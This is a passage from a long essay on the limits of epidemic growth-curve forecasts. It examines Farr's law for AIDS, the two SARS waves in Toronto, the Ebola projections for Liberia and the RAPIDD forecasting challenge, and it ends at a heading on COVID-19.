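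The returns are also unreliable. In the first week of February, 209 inspectors sent theirs in late, and The Spectator filled the gap with their figures from the previous week. In early March, The Spectator called the returns "as imperfect as usual" and thought the disease almost stationary, though later figures show a sharp decline that week. Local authorities took over the reporting at about the same time, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard on 22 February, so the way of counting changed just as the counts began to fall.

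Loss of susceptible cattle can't explain much of the epidemic's national decline, because Britain had nearly five million cattle and the plague and the slaughter together had destroyed a little over 200,000 by October 1866. The loss may have mattered locally, since Cheshire alone had lost 58,500 before the Act, according to a letter from its High Sheriff that The Spectator summarised.

The Medical Officer of Health for Hackney wrote in an annual report that deaths had "almost precisely corresponded" with the curve Farr had calculated from the early part of the epidemic, and expected few after June. The officer also argued that prompt slaughter with compensation would have kept the disease from spreading across England if it had begun early. These views are compatible because Farr's curve, like a fitted K, already includes the effect of the controls. An accurate forecast is therefore not evidence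 that the controls were unnecessary. Comparing counties that banned cattle movements early with counties that did not would test the controls better than the national total does.

### Two hundred thousand cases of AIDS

In a 1990 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir applied Farr's law to AIDS in the United States. They used the annual number of new cases from 1982 to 1987, which rose from 920 to 19,333. The growth had slowed each year, and a normal curve fitted the six counts closely.

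Nishiura (2007), in *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan*, gives Bregman and Langmuir's constant second ratio as 0.8647. Their forecast for 1988 was 21,978 cases, 1.137 times the 1987 figure. Multiplying 1.137 by 0.8647 gives 0.983, so the forecast for 1989 was slightly lower, at 21,604. The next ratio, 0.850, gave 18,363 for 1990, and by 1995 the annual number was down to 921. The peak fell in late 1988, more than a year before their paper appeared. Bregman and Langmuir estimated the whole epidemic at around 200,000 cases, followed by a low level of continuing infection. The annual figures on their curve total only about 145,000, so the published estimate presumably allows for cases that those counts left out.

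By the end of January 1990 the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) had already received reports of 121,645 cases. Its count passed 200,000 by the end of 1991 and 500,000 in 1995. The CDC broadened its definition of AIDS in 1993, which accounts for some of the later cases, but the count had exceeded the forecast total before then.

According to Nishiura, specialists objected almost immediately that a survey of HIV infection in the late 1980s implied about five times as many infected people as the total number of AIDS cases forecast. With the treatments of the time, most of those people could expect to develop AIDS eventually. The survey therefore provided a check on the epidemic's final size that did not depend on the shape of the case curve.

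### Why the bell curve failed

AIDS in the United States was several epidemics in different places and groups. According to Silver's summary in *Articles Alert* of a CDC workshop report of November 1990, new cases had levelled off in New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles, which had accounted for nearly half the national total in early 1985. Cases were rising slowly among gay men, and faster among people who injected drugs and children infected around birth. The national slowdown was real, but it came largely from the epidemics that had started first.

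Farr's rule can fail in this situation even if each epidemic follows it. Suppose one epidemic produces 100, 400, 800, 800, 400 and 100 cases in successive years, so that its second ratio is always 0.5. An identical epidemic begins in another group three years later. The combined counts are about 100, 400, 810, 900, 800, 900, 810, 400 and 100. A forecaster who applied the rule after the third year would expect about 2,700 cases in all, about half the eventual total.

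The long delay between HIV infection and AIDS made the forecast worse. In their own projections, Japanese researchers used a distribution of this delay with a median of about eight and a half years. On that distribution, about 6% of people infected in 1984 would have developed AIDS within three years, so counts that ended in 1987 contained almost no information about recent infections. The delay is also skewed, with some people remaining well for much longer than the median, so AIDS cases would have had a long tail even if HIV infections had risen and fallen symmetrically. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* describes how an assumption of symmetry also failed in the bell-shaped COVID-19 forecasts for the United States in 2020.

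Back-calculation, the main statistical alternative, directly uses the delay between infection and AIDS. Researchers estimate how many people became infected in each past year, multiply each number by the share expected to develop AIDS after that many years, and add up the results. The method could still be inaccurate. According to *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold*, the CDC's successive projections started high and came down towards the reported numbers, but forecasters could correct them as they learned more about infections and the delay. Bregman and Langmuir's forecast did not use either kind of information, and Nishiura faults it for giving no reason why the epidemic should follow a normal curve.

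### Who acted on the forecast

An official who trusted the forecast in early 1990 would have concluded that the worst year was over and that fewer than 80,000 cases remained to be reported. The official would have expected hospitals to need fewer AIDS beds each year, and almost none for new patients by 1995. A health department could have used the forecast to argue against building clinics or expanding prevention among people who injected drugs, one of the groups in which cases were rising fastest.

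There is little sign that anyone did so. Nishiura concludes that the study had little impact on American public health because specialists criticised it so quickly. It kept some standing among non-specialists, though. A general policy review listed it as "a more conservative estimate", which is accurate in the sense that the number was low but would mislead anyone planning hospital beds, who would need a high estimate to be cautious. Several later articles cited the study as an established theory of why AIDS cases or HIV infections decline.

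In Japan, a weak extrapolation had more influence. A working group organised by the health ministry assumed that HIV infections would grow in a straight line, and its forecasts of AIDS cases proved much too high. An official committee had declined to endorse any single method, but the group's figures were the ones most often treated as official because no other researchers published predictions regularly.

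## SARS in Toronto, 2003: a curve that levelled off and rose again

Toronto's 2003 outbreak of SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a pneumonia caused by a new coronavirus, came in two waves, whereas the American AIDS counts merged several overlapping epidemics into one curve. Officials believed the outbreak was over before they discovered the second wave. Researchers later fitted growth curves that closely matched the sizes of both waves, but even an accurate estimate of the first wave's final size, K, would have been a poor reason to relax precautions.

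### The first wave

A traveller brought the virus home from a Hong Kong hotel on 23 February. According to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Interim Report on the SARS outbreak in the Greater Toronto Area* (2003), the traveller's son went to a hospital emergency room on 7 March and infected two other patients. One of them infected 15 people. The other had a heart attack, so nobody suspected SARS, and he infected 11 people before doctors transferred him to a second hospital, where he and his wife infected 10 more.

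The first hospital closed on 25 March. The SARS Commission's *Relaxation of Precautions at North York General Hospital*, part of the final report of Ontario's public inquiry, describes the orders that followed. On 27 March the province told emergency staff in the Toronto area to wear gloves, gowns, eye protection and N95 respirators (close-fitting filter masks). Two days later it required respirators for all staff throughout those hospitals and barred most visitors.

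By 19 April Ontario had reported 249 probable and suspect cases and 14 deaths, and new cases were falling. Doctors detected no cases after 20 April, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (2003). The World Health Organization (WHO) advised against non-essential travel to Toronto on 23 April and lifted the advice a week later. UN News' *WHO to take Toronto off SARS precautionary travel advisory* (2003) attributes the lifting to fewer probable cases, 20 days without community transmission, no newly confirmed exported cases, and Canadian assurances about screening. On 14 May the WHO took Toronto off its list of areas with recent local transmission, and on 17 May Ontario lifted its state of emergency.

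### The second wave

Hospitals relaxed their precautions in stages. From 14 April the province no longer required respirators throughout lower-risk hospitals, but North York General Hospital kept its stricter rule until 7 May. On 13 May the province's "new normal" directives ended routine SARS precautions for all patient contact in emergency departments and critical care. North York General relaxed its emergency department's rules two days later.

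SARS was already spreading there. A 96-year-old patient with a fractured pelvis had developed a fever on the orthopaedic ward in early April, and doctors attributed the symptoms to other illnesses. On 20 May a rehabilitation hospital reported five patients with fevers, one of whom had stayed on the same ward. Investigators then found eight unrecognised SARS patients at North York General, which closed to other new admissions on 23 May. By 9 June they had traced 79 new cases to exposure at the hospital, 78 of them apparently exposed before it closed. Toronto's last case was on 12 June, and the WHO took the city off its list again on 2 July, as CIDRAP News' *SARS in Toronto considered contained* (2003) reported.

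The first wave infected 257 people and the second an estimated 118. The SARS Commission's *The Story of SARS* gives a total of 44 deaths. The second wave accounted for 17 of them, which leaves 27 for the first. The growth-curve studies use smaller case counts, 144 and 105, apparently because they leave out suspect cases.

### Forecasts for Singapore, Hong Kong and Beijing

Zhou and Yan (2003), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Epidemic in Asia*, fitted Richards curves to cumulative case reports up to mid-May.

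| City | Daily cases falling since | Forecast K (95% range) | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 12 April | 207 (191 to 223) | 206 |
| Hong Kong | 2 April | 1,748 (1,619 to 1,777) | 1,755 |
| Beijing | 29 April | 2,595 (2,541 to 2,649) | 2,631 |

The Beijing forecast is dated 21 May 2003, before anyone knew the outcome, although the journal did not publish it until December. All three totals fell within the forecast ranges, but most of the cases had already happened. Singapore had reported 189 probable cases by 23 April, according to the SARS Commission's *WHO Travel Advisory*, and its last case came four days after the data ended.

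Beijing was a harder test, because daily cases had been falling for only two weeks and the city still reported 39 on 14 May. Zhou and Yan's fitted curve put Beijing at about 2,350 cases by that date, so the forecast covered roughly the last 250. It was still a good forecast, 36 cases too low, which is 1.4% of the total but about 13% of the cases still to come.

Zhou and Yan stated that their forecasts assumed effective measures would continue, and that their end dates also assumed no imported cases. They described one part of the Richards equation as measuring how effective the interventions were. Hsieh, Lee and colleagues (2004), in *SARS Epidemiology Modeling*, objected that the fitted parameters describe only the end result of whatever measures were in force. The fit therefore didn't show what would happen if those measures changed, for example if a city stopped isolating patients.

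Hsieh and colleagues also tested how early a forecast could have worked in Taiwan, which had 346 cases. They cut off the completed record at successive dates and refitted the curve to estimate K, the final number of cases. K was 876 with data to 28 April, five days before the inflection point, and 205 with data to 5 May, two days after it. It then rose to 253, 334 and, with data to 20 May, 342. They concluded that a forecast needs about two weeks of data beyond the inflection point. An official following these estimates from 5 May would have seen K rise by two thirds in 15 days while daily cases were falling, and might have mistaken the rise for a failure of containment.

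### Fitting Toronto afterwards

Hsieh and Cheng (2006), in *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, did the same for Toronto. Despite the title, they fitted the curves after the outbreak, using cases arranged by the date symptoms began. The K values for the second wave include the first wave's cases.

| Data up to | K | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 60 | 55 to 65 |
| 4 April | 141 | 116 to 165 |
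| 14 April | 143 | 137 to 148 |
| 26 April | 144 | 142 to 146 |
| 25 May | 223 | 200 to 247 |
| 29 May | 271 | 241 to 302 |
| 31 May | 253 | 244 to 261 |
| 4 June | 249 | 247 to 251 |

The fitted inflection points were 25 March and 24 May. On 25 March, the estimate of K was less than half the first wave's eventual 144 cases, and its error range fell far short of that total. Ten days later, the estimate was nearly right. In the second wave, K took between seven and eleven days to settle near the true total of 249.

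Nobody could have produced these estimates so early in the outbreak, because patients enter the official count only after diagnosis. In *SARS outbreaks in Ontario, Hong Kong and Singapore*, Chowell, Fenimore and colleagues noted that the number of reported Canadian cases more than doubled between 30 and 31 March, and concluded that doctors were rapidly diagnosing people who were already ill. Hsieh and Cheng estimated that new infections had peaked on 20 March, so a forecaster using the daily reports would have seen cases surge eleven days after the peak.

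A change in reporting also distorted the case counts in the second wave. PBS (2003) reported that the number of probable cases in the new cluster rose from 13 to 33 on 29 May because Canada had broadened its definition of a probable case at the WHO's urging. A forecaster who fitted a curve to those counts would have treated the increase as 20 new cases in a day.

Hsieh and Cheng estimated the dates of peak infection by subtracting an average incubation period of five days from the inflection points. Their estimates, 20 March and 19 May, both fall before the main response. The first is a week before the first provincial directive, and the second is four days before North York General closed. The response may still have made a difference, because a smooth curve fitted to the cases will peak some days before a hospital closes even if the closure abruptly stops infections there.

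### Why a second wave needs a second curve

In a Richards curve, daily cases depend only on the cumulative total, so they cannot climb again once the total nears K, the final size of the outbreak. With Hsieh and Cheng's values for the first wave, the curve gives about one new case a week when the total reaches 143, and fewer after that. A researcher who fits a single curve to both waves has to treat the pause between them as noise and spread the cases over one long rise.

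Hsieh and Cheng fitted the two waves with a multi-stage Richards model, which joins separate curves end to end. The researcher refits the first curve each day as data arrive. If its parameters settle and then start to drift, a new wave may have begun. The researcher then finds the low point in daily cases between the two waves, subtracts the cases up to that point, and fits a new curve to the rest. Hsieh, Fisman and Wu later used a two-phase version for pandemic influenza in Canada (*On epidemic modeling in real time*, 2010), and other researchers fitted two phases to Ebola in Guinea.

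Hsieh and Cheng's own estimates don't support their claim that this method could have detected Toronto's second wave by 2 May, five days after the low point on 27 April. K was 144.1 with data to 28 April, 144.4 with data to 30 April and 144.8 with data to 2 May. That is a rise of less than one case, well inside the error range. The estimated date of the low point was also unstable. Each estimate had a 95% range about eight hours wide, yet adding two days of data could move the date by more than two days, and it did not stay at 27 April until the data reached 18 May. More fundamentally, hospital staff did not recognise the cases that began the second wave until after 20 May, so those cases were missing from any table available to officials on 2 May.

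Chowell, Tariq and Hyman (2019), in *A novel sub-epidemic modeling framework for short-term forecasting epidemic waves*, instead add together overlapping curves, each representing an outbreak in one group or place. Every sub-epidemic follows a generalised logistic curve:

Cᵢ' = r A Cᵢᵖ (1 - Cᵢ/Kᵢ)

Here Cᵢ is the cumulative number of cases in sub-epidemic i. A is a switch that is 1 from the start for the first sub-epidemic. For each later one, it is 0 until the previous sub-epidemic passes a threshold number of cases, and then becomes 1. The size of sub-epidemic i is Kᵢ = K₀e^(-q(i-1)), where K₀ is the size of the first and q sets how quickly the sizes decline.

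Suppose K₀ is 100, q is 0.5 and the threshold is 50 cases. The first sub-epidemic passes 50 and starts a second of about 61 cases, which also passes 50 and starts a third of about 37. The third is too small to start a fourth, so the total is about 197. If the threshold were 65, the second would be too small to start a third, and the total would be about 161. As with the simpler curves, equally good fits can give different forecasts, a limitation acknowledged in the 2019 paper.

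According to the paper, the model forecast the second surge of SARS in Singapore, which single-peak curves could not do. But Singapore's two waves overlapped, peaking in mid-March and early April, and the forecasts extended at most ten days ahead. The researchers made them years later, using cases arranged by the date symptoms began. The forecasts are evidence that the model can follow a surge already under way, which is useful for planning hospital beds, but not that it can predict a new outbreak after weeks without reported cases.

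### What the officials relied on

Case counts and expert advice, rather than a forecast, appear to have guided the decision to relax. Zhou and Yan did not study Toronto, and Hsieh and Cheng published their study more than two years later. Ontario Premier Ernie Eves told the inquiry that he signed the order ending the emergency only after repeatedly asking whether it was right. The SARS Commission's *Did Politics Intrude?* recounts that senior provincial health and security officials assured him that the absence of new cases and the advice of medical and scientific experts justified it. The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed to end the emergency prematurely, though it noted that everyone wanted the outbreak to be over.

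Chowell, Fenimore and colleagues did produce a forecast of a kind. During the outbreak they built a transmission model with Canadian data up to 18 April, and found that Toronto could plausibly contain SARS. They could fit the data only by assuming that, after 26 March, doctors diagnosed patients within about three days instead of six and isolation reduced a diagnosed patient's infectiousness to a tenth or less of an undiagnosed patient's. Containment in the model therefore depended on faster diagnosis and effective isolation, and a researcher could have weakened the isolation to see what followed. There is no sign that the province used the model for this.

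The WHO removed Toronto from its list under a rule that required 20 days, twice the maximum incubation period, to pass after the last locally infected patient was isolated or died. The rule depends on doctors finding every case, which was unlikely in Toronto because the case definition required recent contact with a known SARS patient or a recent visit to an affected place. A patient infected through an unnoticed chain of transmission did not meet it. A growth curve fitted to the official counts in mid-May would have missed the same patients. Its K would have been almost equal to the number of cases already reported, with a narrow error range, and might have made officials more confident without giving them any new information.

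Hsieh and Cheng's K of 144 was correct for the first wave, but it would have held for the whole outbreak only if hospitals kept up their precautions and doctors found the remaining patients. Even a perfect forecast of the first wave therefore could not have shown that it was safe to relax the precautions. Doctors were already missing patients by late April, when SARS was passing between patients and visitors at North York General while precautions were still in force. More hospital staff fell ill after the precautions ended, and the Public Health Agency of Canada judged that relaxing them had probably contributed.

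Actively looking for unexplained fevers and pneumonia in hospitals would have provided better evidence. The SARS Commission's *Victory Declared* identifies the lack of any effective surveillance programme as the clearest cause of the second wave. There had been some warning. On the morning of 7 May, North York General told its staff that a third psychiatric patient was under investigation for SARS, with no known source of infection. Outside experts thought that none of the three had the disease. At five that afternoon, the hospital announced that staff in most areas could stop wearing respirators.

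## Ebola in Liberia, 2014: five thousand cases or more than a million

During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa in 2014, many research groups published forecasts, with totals ranging from a few thousand cases to more than a million. The forecasts covered different areas and periods, but they differed mainly in whether they assumed growth would slow.

The epidemic began in Guinea around December 2013 and spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone. By 31 August 2014 the three countries had reported 3,685 cases. Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are sick with it or have died from it. No vaccine was ready for use, so containment depended on isolating patients and burying the dead safely.

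### Three forecasts

The CDC published the best-known forecast on 26 September. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, projected that without further measures or changes in behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million including unreported ones.

The researchers' spreadsheet model divided patients into those in hospital, those at home or in the community with precautions against infection, and those at home without effective isolation. Patients in the first two groups each infected fewer than one other person on average, so the epidemic grew through the third. The researchers adjusted the share of patients in each group, the infection rates and the number of imported cases until the model's output looked close to the reports up to late August. An expert estimate of the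 hospital beds in use on 28 August was about 2.5 times the number the model implied, so they multiplied reported cases by 2.5 to allow for under-reporting.

In the model, the two countries had about 8,000 reported cases on 30 September. To reach 550,000 in the next 112 days, the total would have had to double about every 18 days. A moderate slowdown, to doubling every 25 days, would have cut the January total by two thirds, to about 180,000.

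Lewnard, Ndeffo Mbah and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamics and control of Ebola virus transmission in Montserrado, Liberia*, modelled transmission in the county that contains the capital, Monrovia. They fitted their model to cases and deaths reported from 14 June to 23 September and estimated a starting R of 2.49. Assuming behaviour and control efforts stayed as they were on 23 September, they projected about 171,000 cases by 15 December, about 43,000 of them reported. According to Chowell and colleagues, the study implied that about 27% of Monrovia's population would be infected by the time the epidemic ended in late 2015.

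Lewnard and colleagues used the model mainly to compare interventions. They modelled a package of 4,800 new treatment beds (the United States had pledged 1,700), much faster detection of cases and protective kits for households. It would prevent up to 137,000 cases by mid-December if it began on 15 October, 98,000 if it began on 31 October and 54,000 if it began on 15 November.

Chowell and colleagues thought exponential growth in Liberia was already over. Using reports available by 23 October, they fitted a logistic curve to 26 cumulative case counts starting on 18 June and checked it against 14 later ones. The curve levelled off at about 5,000 reported cases, with a 95% range of 4,574 to 5,445.

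| Forecast | Latest data | Assumption | Reported cases forecast | Cases actually reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meltzer and colleagues, Liberia and Sierra Leone | Late August | No new measures or changes in behaviour | 550,000 by 20 January | At most about 19,500 by 25 January |
| Lewnard and colleagues, Montserrado | 23 September | Behaviour and control stay the same | 43,000 by 15 December | About 3,900 by 7 December |
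| Chowell and colleagues, Liberia | Up to 23 October | Growth keeps slowing along a logistic curve | 5,000 in all | 6,525 by 31 October, about 10,700 in all |

The outcomes for the first two forecasts are approximate. The CDC's *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2015) gives 22,092 cases for the three countries by 25 January, including at least 2,569 in Guinea, which the CDC's projection did not cover. The Montserrado figure is half of Liberia's total, because *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases* (Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues, 2014) found that the county accounted for about half of the country's cases.

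The logistic forecast was a little under half of Liberia's final count. The Montserrado forecast for December was about 11 times the reported count, and even the bottom of its 95% range, about 20,000 reported cases, was five times that count. The CDC's projection for January was about 28 times the reported total.

The CDC's model was accurate over short periods. Eleven days after its data ended, its figure for Liberia was 9% too high. Washington and Meltzer (2015) later noted in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* that the model would have projected about 23,000 reported cases in Liberia by 31 October, two months after the data ended, if no further action were taken. This was 3.5 times the actual 6,525.

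### Why the transmission models overshot

Liberia's weekly cases peaked at 509 on 14–20 September, according to the CDC's November update, *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2014). The data behind the CDC's projection ended about two weeks before the peak week, when cases were still rising quickly. Lewnard and colleagues' data ended three days after the peak week, too soon to show a clear decline. Both teams then projected months ahead on the assumption that conditions would not change.

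Chowell and colleagues had another month of reports, so the three forecasts are not a fair test of growth curves against transmission models. They pointed out that Lewnard and colleagues had estimated six parameters from ten observations, which may have made a recent change in transmission hard to detect. A transmission model can follow a slowdown if researchers update it as data arrive. Shaman, Yang and Kandula (2014) updated their model every week in *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak* and found some evidence by late October that growth was slowing in Liberia.

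National totals also hid how the disease was spreading locally. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) found that outbreaks in individual districts usually grew more slowly than exponentially and levelled off after a few generations of infection. Most transmission happened within families and households, so patients soon had few new people left to infect. The national curve looked exponential because the disease kept spreading to new districts. The district data showing this became public only in November 2014, after the main surge.

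### Why the logistic curve still fell short

Growth in Liberia slowed in September and October, broadly as it does in a logistic curve. The slowdown began before most international help arrived. Chowell and colleagues thought the likely causes were people keeping their distance, patient isolation and changes in funeral practices.

Liberia's total passed the top of the forecast range, 5,445, between 23 and 31 October, about three weeks before the paper came out on 20 November. Chowell and colleagues reported that their curve agreed well with the counts available on 23 October, so the total was presumably still within or below the range then. By 31 October it was 6,525. It had risen by at least 1,080 cases in eight days, nearly double what Liberia would have reported in that time at the pace of its peak week. New infections can't explain that rise in a slowing epidemic, so many of the added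 cases must have been older ones that had only just been counted.

The forecast would probably have failed even without this jump, because reported cases kept rising after the curve had nearly levelled off. A logistic curve would add only about 100 cases between 11 November and 7 December if it had a K of 5,000, grew at the rate implied by Chowell and colleagues' starting R of 2.4, and passed through Liberia's 2,407 reported cases on 9 September. Liberia's reported total rose by 841 in that period, from 6,878 to 7,719, according to the CDC's November update and its December update, *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2014). One likely reason for the continued rise is that the national count combined local outbreaks that had started at different times.

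The 95% range, which came from a least-squares fit to cumulative counts, covered neither problem.

Even the final count is a doubtful standard for judging the forecast, because it includes suspected and probable cases as well as confirmed ones. Liberia had only 3,138 confirmed cases by 25 January 2015, well below the bottom of the logistic range. The forecast covered all three categories, so it was too low when compared with the matching count. But an official planning beds would need to know how many suspected patients actually had Ebola, and could not learn that from K.

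### Sierra Leone, Guinea and the advice for Liberia

Chowell and colleagues had read the rising K in Sierra Leone and Guinea as a sign that transmission was still high. They were right about Sierra Leone, where weekly cases kept increasing until mid-November and peaked at 748. In Guinea, weekly cases peaked at 292 in the week of 5–11 October. Guinea had gone through two phases of growth, so the researchers fitted only the more recent one.

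The curve's performance in Liberia is less impressive because successive curves in Sierra Leone and Guinea forecast totals that proved too low. The fit in Liberia was useful because outside evidence supported it, including field reports of declining transmission in at least two counties.

Chowell and colleagues favoured keeping the existing measures despite their low forecast, partly because of the number of people still susceptible. They also expected the final stage of control to be long, with a risk of new cases arriving from neighbouring countries for months. They warned that cases might have gone unreported, and that new waves could follow if people or officials relaxed their precautions. They thought the American beds and foreign health workers would still help relieve an overstretched health system, which had neglected other diseases during the epidemic.

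An official who cancelled those beds because K was 5,000 would therefore have acted against the forecasters' advice and planned for fewer than half of the cases that Liberia eventually reported.

### A formula that misjudges R at the peak

Chowell and colleagues also used their curve to estimate how R was changing. Their formula was:

R = (1 - C/K)e^(rT)

Here e^(rT) is the starting R, which they put at 2.4 for Liberia, using a generation interval, T, of 15 days.

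Daily cases peak when C is half of K. R should then be about 1, because daily cases have stopped growing, but the formula gives 2.4 × 0.5, or 1.2. It gives 1 at the peak only when the starting R is 2. With a starting R of 1.5, it gives 0.75 at the peak, and it drops below 1 after a third of the eventual cases have occurred, while daily cases are still rising.

The error comes from using the growth rate of the cumulative total, r(1 - C/K), which stays positive until the epidemic ends. R depends on whether *new* cases are rising or falling. On a logistic curve, daily cases are rC(1 - C/K), and their growth rate is r(1 - 2C/K), which is zero at the peak and negative afterwards. Putting this rate into the usual conversion gives:

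R = e^(r(1 - 2C/K)T)

The table compares the two formulas for a starting R of 2.4.

| Share of final cases so far, C/K | Published formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 0.25 | 1.80 | 1.55 |
| 0.5 (peak in daily cases) | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The published formula overstates R until about 70% of cases have occurred and understates it after that. With the Liberian values, its estimate of R reaches 1 about six days after the peak. Late in the epidemic, the formula makes control look much stronger than it is, which is the more dangerous error for an official considering relaxing measures.

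The corrected formula is still an approximation, because it assumes steady growth over a generation. On the same curve, daily cases at the peak are 1.2 times their level 15 days earlier, and 15 days after the peak they have fallen to 0.83 of it. An R of 1 is a reasonable value between those two ratios. The published formula also gives 1.2, but this match with the first ratio is a coincidence. With a starting R of 3, the first ratio would be 1.33 and the published formula would give 1.5.

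The error affected the published estimates. Chowell and colleagues put R in Liberia at 1.7 around 6 September and 1.3 on 1 October. The October estimate is still well above 1, although the peak week had ended more than a week earlier. It is also hard to reconcile with their formula. With a K of 5,000, an R of 1.3 implies a C/K of 0.46, or about 2,300 cases, but Liberia had already reported 2,407 by 9 September. They may have used a different fit for these estimates.

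Their estimates for the neighbouring countries on 1 October were 1.2 for Sierra Leone and 1.4 for Guinea. Guinea's weekly cases peaked the following week, while Sierra Leone's rose for another six weeks, so the estimates ranked the two countries in the wrong order.

### The dispute over the CDC's projection

The CDC used its projection to argue for a faster response. Its public *Questions and Answers* about the estimates called them "a warning and a call to action". In *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues report that CDC leaders and American officials recommended increasing aid rapidly, based on the modelling and other evidence, including a United Nations needs assessment. By March 2015 ten countries had provided about $2.2 billion, nearly half of it from the United States.

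The overshoot drew criticism once the epidemic had slowed. A 2015 Associated Press story, *CDC's top modeler makes estimates and courts controversy*, said the 1.4 million figure was 65 times worse than what happened. Aaron King, whose simulations had exposed the problem with cumulative counts, told the AP that people lose confidence in public health when dire predictions fail. Peter Doshi of the University of Maryland argued that few people understand modelling well, so officials can bend its numbers to support their goals. Meltzer replied, "I am not sorry", and showed little interest in more elaborate models.

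The factor of 65 overstates the error because it divides an estimate of all cases, including unreported ones, by a count of reported cases. Using reported cases for both gives the factor of about 28, which is still very large.

Meltzer and colleagues had stated clearly that the higher figures would become very unlikely as new measures took effect. In one of their scenarios, the share of patients in treatment units or under other effective precautions rose to 70% by late December, and the epidemic was almost over by 20 January. In another, each month's delay in expanding treatment units roughly tripled peak daily cases. When the CDC published new estimates in January 2015, its *Questions and Answers* (2015) explained that the earlier ones had described what could happen if nobody acted.

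This is a sound defence against the charge that the forecast was simply wrong. The 550,000 figure was a scenario projection whose conditions stopped holding within weeks, so the low outcome neither supports nor refutes it. But the projection assumed that behaviour would stay the same for almost five months, which was never plausible. The epidemiologist Christian Althaus said at the time, in Popular Science's *Why The CDC Thinks 1.4 Million People Might Contract Ebola By February*, that behaviour would change dramatically long before cases reached the millions. Meltzer and colleagues themselves suggested that limiting projections to about three months might be more appropriate.

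A scenario in which Liberians protected themselves before more aid arrived would have been more useful to planners than the headline figure, and so would a forecast over a shorter period. The WHO's projection, published at about the same time, stopped in early November and did not correct for under-reporting. It gave 21,000 cases across the three countries, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *CDC's top disease modeler courts controversy* (2015). Those countries had reported 14,383 cases by 11 November, so the projection was too high by a factor of about 1.5.

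The CDC's defenders also argue that the projection helped to prevent the outcome it described. Keiji Fukuda of the WHO told the Associated Press that it "galvanized countries", and Chowell and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the early dire estimates probably triggered the international response. That is plausible, although the United States announced its largest aid package on 16 September, ten days before the CDC published its figures. Officials may have seen earlier versions. Weekly cases in Liberia also peaked before publication, so aid that followed the projection could not have caused the peak. It may have sped up the decline, and it had more time to affect Sierra Leone.

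Washington and Meltzer later ran the CDC's model again to estimate how much isolation had helped in Liberia between 23 September and 31 October. They concluded that treatment units, community care and safe burials had prevented about 9,100 cases. The original projection for 31 October exceeded the actual count by about 16,500, so changes before 23 September, or errors in the model, must account for the other 7,400. The 9,100 figure also depends on the same model's estimate of what would have happened without the measures, so it is not independent evidence.

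### The simulated Ebola challenge

*Forecasting the 2014 West African Ebola Outbreak*, a review of 26 papers, found that forecasts less than two months ahead were generally more accurate than those more than ten weeks ahead. Two simple statistical models gave the most reliable case counts but could not show the effect of interventions. Several transmission models could, but they needed data that were not available. The forecasts are hard to compare because the teams made them on different dates with different data.

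*The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge* (Viboud, Sun and colleagues, 2018) compared models on four simulated Ebola epidemics. The organisers generated the epidemics with a detailed model of Liberian households, hospitals and burials, then degraded the data to varying degrees with errors and missing reports. Containment eventually succeeded in three of the epidemics and failed in the fourth. Between September and December 2015, eight teams made forecasts at five points in each epidemic, typically two during the rise, one near the peak and two during the decline. At each point they forecast weekly cases one, two, three and four weeks ahead, the size and date of the peak, and the final size of the epidemic, for a total of 140 targets across the four epidemics.

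A team led by Bruce Pell of Arizona State University entered a two-parameter logistic curve, similar to one researchers had used during the real epidemic. Viboud and colleagues also calculated a weighted average of the eight teams' forecasts, giving more weight to models that had done well at earlier points. Their baseline was an autoregressive model, which predicts the next count from the previous three. The table gives the average percentage error in forecasts of weekly cases.

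| Simulated epidemic | Median team | Weighted average of teams | Autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: controlled, good data | 24% | 9% | 31% |
| 2: controlled, intermediate data | 48% | 40% | 37% |
| 3: controlled, poor data | 63% | 46% | 124% |
| 4: uncontrolled, poor data | 24% | 13% | 35% |
| All four | 40% | 27% | 57% |

The logistic curve came last, with an average error in weekly cases more than twice that of any of the six best teams. Its forecasts were also overconfident. Teams had to give a range with a 50% chance of containing the true number, and the average width of the logistic ranges was only a tenth of the forecast. The other entry with such narrow ranges was a model closely related to Farr's law. Across the teams that gave ranges, the 50% ranges contained the true number 39% of the time.

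Two of the three most accurate models had only two parameters, like the logistic curve, so simplicity was not the problem. One of these two let R drift over time, and the best models used only recent data. Pell's team fitted the logistic curve from the first week, so its forecasts for the next month depended on the epidemic's early growth. The team later switched to the generalised logistic, which allows slower-than-exponential early growth, and the forecasts improved significantly. This agrees with findings from the West African districts, although the team made the change after the challenge had ended.

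Forecasts of the final size, by contrast, were typically wrong by 260% to 800% at the first point, but within about 10% to 20% of the true total by the second, just before the peak. These later forecasts look much more accurate than the growth-curve results from Liberia, but the teams knew in advance that every epidemic would include control measures, and in three of the four those measures worked. Officials consulted before the challenge had said that an early forecast of the total would be among the most useful, but it was also among the hardest to make.

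In the uncontrolled epidemic, every model's forecast of the final size was too low, and the median error in the peak date was eight weeks. Yet the typical error in weekly cases was only 24%, as low as in the epidemic with the best data. A team could therefore predict the next few weeks well and still be badly wrong about whether the epidemic was ending.

The cause was a temporary dip in reported cases, produced mainly by the errors the organisers had added. Most teams mistook the dip for a decline in transmission. Even the model that had generated the epidemic did not predict the renewed growth when researchers fitted it to the degraded data. R never fell below 1 in that epidemic, so an official who relaxed measures because of the dip would have done so while cases were still increasing.

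## COVID-19 in China and beyond, early 2020

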